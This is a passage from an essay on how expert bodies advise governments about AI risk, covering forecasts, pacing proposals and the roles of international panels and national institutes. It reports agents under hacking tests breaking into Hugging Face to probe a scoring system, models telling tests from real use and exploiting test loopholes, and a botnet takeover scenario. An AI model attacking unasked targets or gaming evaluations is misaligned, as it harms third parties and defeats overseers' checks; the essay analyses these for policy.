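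The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), acknowledge part of the difficulty in the title of a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

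These results can all be right, because a system can improve quickly on problems with clear answers and still be bad at messy work. An arbiter can report both findings if she says what the task was, what tools the system had and who marked the answers.

The adviser's job gets harder when she is asked whether a system has crossed a danger line. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably but had less than doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed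 the company's early-warning threshold. TheZvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, after the November study, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Whether to announce that the company has crossed the line is therefore partly a value judgement of the kind Rudner described.

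### How likely a catastrophe is, and when

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past ones, so governments have to rely on arguments and forecasts. Most forecasts are about when AI will reach a given level of ability.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

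The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so an official who wants the overall probability by a given date has to multiply by the probability of that. The result is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a different milestone, the "automated coder", much sooner. It arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. It is consistent to expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, since AGI has to master every desk job as well as programming,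 but anyone who expects both has to explain why the other jobs would take another 22 years.

Experts have recently underestimated progress on at least one benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3.1 hours. Naam's objection still applies, because real work may be harder than a benchmark.

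More measurement won't necessarily make the experts agree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. METR (2025) noted in a small pilot survey on AI that speeds up AI research that people disagreed about what the measurements implied as well as about the future.

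None of these dates is a probability of catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, a sufficiently capable system has to exist, the system or someone using it has to do something that could cause one, and every defence has to fail. Suppose one expert puts the chances of these steps by 2050 at 40%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 0.4%. Another expert puts them at 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives 20%. The two differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but by a factor of fifty overall. Both numbers would be too large to ignore under Price's low bar, but an official couldn't use it to decide which one to believe.

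Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report for many governments. Its first edition found only partial evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, and a similarly wide spread in experts' predictions. According to the 2026 edition, AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue steadily or accelerate sharply by 2030.

The probability also depends on what governments and companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This correction is useful because an adviser who gives a single probability has assumed some policy without saying so. Amodei also claims that the right choices can make the risks very small, which is much harder to establish. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains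 that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### What each policy would achieve

The main policy dispute of 2026 was over how fast companies should develop AI. Employees of AI companies raised the issue in a letter in July. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. In his view, a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal the problems researchers needed to study.

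If so, the value of a delay depends on when it comes and how people use it. Nobody has tried one on this scale, so Amodei's estimate is an informed guess. He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic would have to obey the rules he wants, but it could gain if those rules held back its rivals.

In November Amodei again rejected a complete pause and asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles. Companies would assess risks when they began training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block it, and outside evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop new ones, except for safety work. Regulators could stop models that passed certain capability thresholds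 without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic tried a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued and would make up for some of the delay. According to the same article, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's, calling for flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

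Arbiters could answer some of the questions these proposals raise. For example, an evaluator could test whether outsiders can detect a company breaking the waiting period, and engineers could estimate how much research would continue without the newest model. It is much harder to predict whether foreign developers would catch up during a delay, because that depends on decisions their governments haven't made.

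A broker would compare the existing voluntary arrangements with compulsory audits, waiting periods, capability thresholds and a pause. She should include a pause even though Amodei calls it infeasible and undesirable, because the government should judge whether it is desirable. She should also treat doing little as an option with its own consequences. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), companies agreed under the White House's voluntary accord to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent board is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know how well these arrangements will work.

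### How much delay or cost is acceptable

Amodei's September essay includes a reason against delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure many others. Suppose two officials agree that slowing AI by a year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. One may oppose the delay because she gives more weight to patients who would die waiting or to keeping ahead of China, while the other may support it because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it. Their disagreement is about values, so no benchmark or forecast can settle it.

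The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump did not. In October Trump created a federal "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A month later he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and said it would bring riches to willing states, in a post quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). In early December iDNES.cz reported that he did not share the fears of losing control and maintained that nobody could slow development.

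An adviser can challenge Trump on whether the danger is slight and whether governments can slow development, because both questions are partly factual. His view that American leadership and wealth are worth the remaining risk is a value judgement, on which she has no more authority than any other citizen.

Experts may also be a poor guide to what the public would accept. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The government's answer could change without new evidence. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and may accept a different trade-off.

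### The Hugging Face incident

Jasanoff's objection that issues move between categories applied here within a few months. Until July 2026, warnings that AI agents might attack targets nobody had asked them to attack relied mostly on theory and controlled tests. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

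After that, nobody needed a thought experiment to show that a group of agents could do this. Investigators could do an arbiter's work, using records of the agents' messages and actions to establish what had happened.

People still disagreed about what the incident implied. Amodei feared that a more capable group with similar aims could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But he acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and the failure seemed confined to one company. To the last point, he replied that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

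The records support him on what the agents did, but they can't show how capable later agents will be or how much defences will improve. So the incident made one question easier for a science arbiter to answer, while the overall likelihood of a catastrophe stayed uncertain. How much to give up to prevent one was still a question of values.

Jasanoff was therefore right that an adviser can't classify a whole subject once and rely on the result. The debate over whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research moved in the same direction. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected a large speedup, and by November people were arguing about how large the effect was and what it meant.

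### What counts as evidence?

Some researchers want governments to require less evidence before acting and to measure more, while others fear that calls for measurement will become a reason to delay. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and other AI researchers proposed basing AI policy on science and evidence, and they developed the argument in *Science* in July 2025. They pointed out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials generally look for randomised trials or observational data, whereas economic policymakers also accept theories and forecasts.

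The group wanted governments to help produce the missing evidence. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require more disclosure and monitor harm afterwards. They could also protect independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they get around a model's safeguards to test them. The group favoured measuring marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

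In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper and colleagues cited the 2024 proposal and warned that demanding evidence before acting can favour inaction. Bommasani's group shared some of this concern. They recalled how tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and described a dilemma between acting too early on weak evidence and leaving people unprotected while waiting for better evidence.

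They disagree mainly about what a government should do in the meantime. Suppose it will restrict a model only after a trial shows that the model helps untrained people to make a dangerous virus. Developers can then keep releasing the model until somebody runs the trial, which may never happen. A government could instead forbid release until the developer shows that the model is safe. That might keep a useful model off the market for years, because it is very hard to prove that no one could misuse it. Both rules rely on evidence, but they differ in who is worse off when it is lacking.

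Calling some claims "evidence" and others not is boundary work in this argument, because it can determine who counts as an expert. Casper and colleagues cite an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called "Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst". The title puts worries about human survival outside science before anyone has examined the reasons for them. Naam makes a milder distinction when he urges people to stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists". He praises the forecasters he criticises and gives data for his view, but his labels still make a forecast sound less scientific than a company's usage figures. People who want more caution can do boundary work in the other direction by presenting a survey of expert opinion as a measurement of the danger.

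An adviser can avoid much of this by describing each piece of evidence and its strength. A forecast is good evidence of what informed people expect but weaker evidence of what will happen. Usage data show what AI does at work today but not what it will do in 2028.

The AI companies that governments may want to regulate hold much of the evidence about the risk. If officials must wait for proof, those companies can influence when rules begin by choosing what to publish and which researchers to let in, even if they have honest reasons for secrecy. This is a strong argument for requiring disclosure before people agree on how great the danger is.

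Bommasani's group also suggested studying "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to a particular finding. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could still agree on such a rule. Amodei's capability thresholds are similar, but as Diario TI points out, he proposes no numbers and would leave them to a qualified agency. That agency would have to decide how much unproven danger to tolerate when it set each threshold. Companies would have every reason to dispute the measurements as their models approached a threshold.

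## Which roles do the bodies that assess AI risk for governments play?

An agency that sets danger thresholds for AI needs someone to tell it what the systems can do and how they might go wrong. Two international panels and two national testing institutes, in Britain and the United States, now advise governments on this, and a temporary group of experts advised California in 2025. None of them describes its role in Pielke's terms, but their documents show who appoints the experts, who sets their questions, who approves the text, whether the experts recommend policy, and where they draw the line between science and policy. Climate scientists and governments settled these points for climate advice decades ago, and the UN's AI panel has adopted part of their approach.

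### The climate precedent

Governments created the IPCC in 1988. They nominate scientists, and a bureau they elect picks the authors. Governments also set the broad questions by agreeing the outline of each report before it is written. The authors write long chapters, which other experts and governments review, and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with authors in the room, and approve a sentence only when nobody objects. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't keep an accurate sentence that a government won't accept.

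This procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the summary afterwards, but it also lets delegates cut useful material. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had coordinated a chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the text on that subject from the draft summary. He said they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable.

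The IPCC calls its reports "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Authors may estimate how far the sea would rise if emissions stayed high, how much less it would rise if they fell, and what the cuts would cost. They shouldn't tell governments which future to choose. They can therefore act as science arbiters or honest brokers, but not as issue advocates.

Pielke nevertheless accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, because it claimed neutrality while its leaders supported particular policies on emissions. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, reviewed the IPCC at the request of the UN and the IPCC. It warned that advocacy by the IPCC's leaders could only hurt the organisation's credibility.

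Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's group on reducing emissions, described the scientists' role differently in 2014. In *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values*, he and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Scientists can show several routes to a temperature limit, with the cost of each, without recommending that limit. Sometimes governments have chosen the limit themselves. In 2015 they asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5°C, so scientists who described the cuts this limit would require were answering the governments' question. This is a convincing defence of any chapter that says what cuts would be needed if governments chose a given limit. It doesn't excuse a chair who calls for cuts in interviews, and scientists still leave out routes they think aren't worth including.

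### The International AI Safety Report

In 2023 the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. According to IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations, the British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February.

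Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to advise Bengio. The countries include China but not the United States. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed a draft. The writers considered all comments but had full discretion over the content, so governments could object to a sentence but, unlike at the IPCC, could not veto it. A government that dislikes the report can also ignore it more easily, because it never agreed to the text.

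The summit's declaration drew attention to dangers at the "frontier" of AI, such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. Within that mandate, the report is organised around what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it poses, and how people can manage them. It makes no specific policy recommendations. In effect, it separates how well a safeguard works, which it discusses, from whether a government should require it, which it leaves to politicians.

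Readers sometimes mistake a description for a recommendation. A heading in the executive summary states that layering several approaches makes risk management more robust, and IISD told its readers that the report recommends doing so. Similarly, someone who explains that two locks are harder to pick than one is only describing locks, but a listener who fears burglars will hear advice. An arbiter can't prevent this, but she can state an option's drawbacks along with its benefits.

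Two ministers also wrote forewords. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, predicts that a shared understanding of AI will build trust and help deliver prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Both signed their forewords, so readers can tell the ministers' hopes from the scientists' findings.

Bengio's team therefore acts mostly as a science arbiter, though it chooses many of its own questions. When it discusses the future, it comes closer to Jasanoff's broker of scientific alternatives, because it presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

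### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends after an open call. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel is asked to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and may add shorter briefs on subjects it considers necessary. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

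The UN General Assembly adopted these rules without a vote, but the members were put to one. In February 2026 it approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. Inquirer Plus quotes an American representative who refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and who complained that the selection had not been transparent. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Both American complaints concern the panel's legitimacy rather than its members' expertise.

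The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the IPCC's formula but not its line-by-line approval, so the panel's members control their own text. They committed to staying out of policy, but some sentences in their *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, are hard to read as anything but policy advice. For example, they write that AI's benefits for education and mental health require "dedicated investments and policies" to give people fair access. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) describes the report as urging governments to cooperate more and to invest in technical expertise.

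At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He isn't a member of the panel, and a politician or diplomat is entitled to draw that conclusion from the science. But an official who hears the findings and the call to action at the same event may attribute both to the scientists.

The panel also describes the case for acting early differently from Bengio's February report, which warns that governments that act too soon may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence may arrive too late to use. Both statements are defensible, but the panel's version gives a minister one more reason to act and omits a reason to hesitate. Overall, the panel is a science arbiter whose report contains some mild advocacy for stronger public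 institutions.

### New names for two institutes

Britain's institute is an in-house science arbiter. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the government controls its leadership and remit. Its staff test AI models and research the most serious risks. When the government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, ministers said that it was not a regulator and would not determine regulation.

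On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the new name is meant to reflect, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle said in the release that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

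If both men were right, the government mainly changed how it described the work. "Safety" can include problems such as a recruitment program that discriminates against women, whereas "security" suggests spies, soldiers and police. Kyle made the announcement at a security conference in Munich, along with plans for joint work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

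According to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the original institute was meant to study whether humanity might lose control of a superintelligence. The press release describing the renamed institute doesn't mention this danger. Ten days later, however, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited Bengio's first report and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. It called the renamed institute critical to dealing with these risks. Both descriptions of the institute can be true, just as they could when the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science differently to different audiences.

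In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, the government's standards agency, so the Commerce Department sets its tasks. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would instead concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

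Lutnick's use of the word "demonstrable" was boundary work. An evaluator can test whether a model helps someone write malicious code, but in 2025 nobody could demonstrate a large-scale loss of control, so people who feared one had to rely on theory, forecasts and small experiments. Lutnick's wording suggested that such arguments were not a proper basis for CAISI's work. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, officials could study that kind of behaviour as a demonstrable risk without changing the mandate.

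Unlike the British institute, CAISI is also expected by the Commerce Department to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to help the United States dominate international AI standards. CAISI is a science arbiter when it tests models and an issue advocate when it argues against foreign rules. It advocates openly, so Pielke's charge of stealth would not apply. Combining these roles is still awkward, because CAISI also evaluates foreign competitors' models. A French official who reads that a Chinese model has serious security flaws may believe the test and still wonder why CAISI chose to run it.

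Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was glad that its core mission would continue under a new name. Later events partly support him. The old institute had set up a taskforce on AI and national security, which kept expanding under CAISI and included people from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In both countries the institutes kept testing, but ministers changed which dangers the institutes could most easily present as part of their job.

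### California's expert report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a group that would advise the state on workable rules. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The group controlled the text and took no position on any particular bill.

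They did compare options, most clearly when they discussed which developers a law should cover. Legislators could decide by the size of the company, the cost or computing power of training, what the model can do, or how many people use it. None of these works perfectly. For instance, a company with few employees can build a powerful model, and computing power is easy to measure early but only roughly indicates what a model can do. By setting out these drawbacks, they gave legislators a choice of thresholds, as an honest broker would.

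They were issue advocates on other points, arguing for more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They gave their reasons openly, including that tobacco and oil companies had kept what they knew from the public. But they did not examine licensing, a pause or the absence of new rules in the same detail. Newsom had asked for workable rules just after rejecting a strict bill, so his request had already made some options less likely to appear.

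In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protected whistleblowers. Legislators had followed much of the advice on disclosure, but they set their own threshold for what counted as a large developer, combining the computing power used in training with annual revenue above $500 million.

Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He could recommend greater transparency in the California report but not in the international one, because the groups that wrote them had different rules. A scientist who moves between such bodies therefore changes role while holding the same views.

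| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Does it recommend policy? | Role in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International AI Safety Report** | Britain commissioned it, and governments nominate advisers | Governments at the 2023 summit, then the writers | Chair and writers | No | Science arbiter, and broker of scientific alternatives |
| **UN panel** | General Assembly | General Assembly, then the panel | The panel | Officially not | Science arbiter, with some advocacy |
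| **UK AI Security Institute** | Government | Government | Institute, within a ministry | Not part of its job | Science arbiter |
| **CAISI** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | CAISI, within the department | It opposes some foreign rules | Science arbiter and open issue advocate |
| **California group** | Governor | Governor | Authors | Yes, but no specific bill | Honest broker on thresholds, open issue advocate on disclosure |

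### Which risks count

A body can mislead a government by leaving out some risks, even if it reports the others accurately. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier, where there is least evidence, and to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will see more about loss of control and less about discrimination than one who reads only the UN panel's report.

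The choice of risks also affects which experts governments need. They need biologists and intelligence officers if the list starts with biological weapons, and psychologists if it starts with children's mental health. Bodies that leave out military AI, as the UN panel must, can't tell a government much about some of the uses most likely to kill people.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's subject is political whatever its members intend. Its members have to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity, and he doesn't think a promise to avoid both optimism and pessimism makes those decisions apolitical. His main complaint is that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and asks only how more countries can share in it, although this may leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies.

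McNeil is right about the choice of topics. The panel's summary discusses dependence on foreign systems, but it presents investment in AI as part of the remedy and doesn't seriously consider that a country might prefer to use less of it. This doesn't make the panel's findings false. Its figure for America's share of the world's largest AI computers, about 75%, is just as useful to someone who wants poorer countries to build their own as to someone who wants them to avoid AI. The panel could answer much of his objection by explaining how it chose its topics and letting outsiders propose others.

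### How authors report disagreement

At the IPCC, a government can block a sentence from the summary by objecting to it. The AI panels have looser rules on dissent. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm broad agreement with their report but don't have to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues go further and state that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including the chair.

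These disclaimers spare scientists from having to defend sentences they dislike, but an official learns very little from them. If 38 of the UN panel's 40 members believed that current training methods can give AI agents dangerous goals of their own, someone could describe that as a broad consensus. Someone could also say so if only 26 believed it, but the official would surely want to know that 14 experts disagreed, and why.

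The UN panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs it with Bengio, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus before the panel would include it. This requirement keeps out weak claims, but it may also keep out the disputed risks on which a government most needs to hear both sides. The *Preliminary Report* partly makes up for this by listing subjects on which members can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps terrorists make biological weapons.

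Bengio's team more often describes who disagrees and about what. For example, it says that some economists expect new jobs to offset those that AI destroys, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. The scenarios for 2030 serve the same purpose. But neither panel names its dissenters or publishes a minority opinion, as judges do, so an outsider can't check how deep a disagreement is or whether members are split by country.

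Officials should also be careful about treating agreement between the two panels as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to his report. Panels in a small field will share experts, who may agree because the evidence is good, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between panels with no one in common.

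### Does anyone compare the options?

None of these bodies gives governments a full honest broker's report on catastrophic AI risk. Roussos's decision table has policies in the rows and possible futures in the columns. The two international panels have done a lot of work on the columns, describing how AI might develop and what might go wrong.

These bodies have done less to set out the policy options. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to managing risk, from testing models before release to helping society recover from an attack. They discuss how well these measures work and their limits, but the measures are mostly practices for developers and general preparations for governments. An official choosing between compulsory audits, a 60-day waiting period and a complete pause needs to know what each would cost, who would pay, how foreign competitors might respond, and how far it would reduce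 the danger under each scenario.

The cells are nearly empty, partly for lack of evidence. The UN panel has listed the rules that companies, countries and international bodies already use, but found little evidence of how well they work. It plans a brief on this question, which could be its best chance to act as a broker. The national institutes could measure, for example, whether a safeguard stops skilled attackers, but neither has a mandate to compare whole policies.

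A panel that is barred from recommending policies can still compare them. Edenhofer's mapmakers compared routes without choosing one, and the Office of Technology Assessment did similar work for the US Congress. The panels may be avoiding policy options because governments find them sensitive, as the IPCC's delegates did in 2014. Writers with full discretion over their text have less reason to worry about that. But to compare options they would need economists, lawyers and people who have run regulatory agencies, and they would have to explain why they included or left out the option of a pause.

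The California group came closest, but it properly compared options on only one fairly narrow question. That may be a reasonable way to start. A panel could take a single decision, such as when a developer must let outsiders test a model, and examine how each option would turn out in several possible futures before attempting anything larger.

### Can slow assessments keep up?

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to eight years. The climate changes slowly enough for most of the findings to remain useful until the next assessment, but AI changes too quickly for that schedule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was already two months behind when it appeared.

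Such a report can quickly go out of date. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. By February 2027, a year after publication, the evidence in Bengio's report will be 14 months old. If the trend continues, leading systems will by then be able to complete tasks 4 times as long (2²) with a doubling time of seven months, or about 11 times as long (2³·⁵) with a doubling time of four. This calculation is rough and applies only to a certain kind of programming task, but an official still should not treat a year-old description of what AI can do as current.

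Bengio's report has already needed reinterpreting. In February it stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. Its press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

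This change comes partly from new evidence and partly from a new definition. The February report used "loss of control" only for AI that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By that definition, the July attack was not a loss of control, because people stopped it. The UN brief uses the term whenever humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a much easier condition to meet. An official who compares the two documents could conclude that the danger grew faster than it did. Since the two panels share a chair, they could agree on their terms or point out where they differ.

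Shorter reports can reduce the delay. Bengio's team issued two brief updates between its first and second editions, and the UN panel published its brief about two months after the attack, partly by releasing an unedited version in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. The brief is careful, as an arbiter's work should be. It separates what the attack showed from what might happen later, and it doesn't predict a severe loss of control. Other statements go further. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and the brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to threats that countries should meet together, so it describes a political response as well as a technical problem.

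The national institutes can work faster still, because they can test a model before the public uses it. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a quick evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. Developers also have reasons to withhold important information. A government that relies only on rapid tests may get recent results that it can't trust.

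Having governments approve each line, as they do at the IPCC, would be even slower. The United States and China, two of the countries that matter most, might spend weeks arguing over a paragraph about a model that its developer had already replaced. Approval makes more sense for material that stays relevant for years. Every few years, governments could agree on definitions, what counts as a serious incident, and what other industries have learned from inspections. Scientists could then update the findings on AI's abilities every few months without needing approval.

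The UN panel warns that safeguards designed today may stop working once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. Even a quickly published report on such a safeguard could therefore be accurate on the day it appeared and wrong about the next model. The report would have to state which systems were tested and when to test the safeguard again.

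## Can one person both advise a government on AI risk and campaign about it?

Yoshua Bengio chairs one international panel on AI risk, co-chairs another, and campaigns for laws to reduce that risk. A legislator who dislikes those laws may wonder whether his campaigning has influenced the panels. Governments have had this problem before, over illegal drugs in Britain and nuclear tests in the United States.

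### David Nutt's dismissal

David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies drugs, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers. British law puts illegal drugs in three classes, which determine the maximum penalties. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the lowest. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, accepted its other recommendations but moved cannabis to class B, citing public perception, policing and the need for caution.

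Nutt (2009) disputed her decision in *Estimating drug harms*, a lecture he gave that July. He said that cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times more likely than non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were 20 times more likely to get lung cancer. The council estimated that preventing one case of schizophrenia would require stopping about 5,000 young men from ever using cannabis. Nutt argued that moving a drug to a higher class as a precaution misleads people about the evidence. The government had also kept ecstasy in class A against the council's advice, and he claimed that in that dispute "we, the scientists, won the intellectual argument".

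That last claim went beyond pharmacology. Nutt based some of his case on a ranking of 20 substances by harm, and suggested that anything more harmful than alcohol might belong in class A. In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson call such rankings fundamentally flawed. A single score hides kinds of harm that nobody can measure on one scale, and usually leaves out the drug's benefits. A drug's harm also depends partly on the laws against it.

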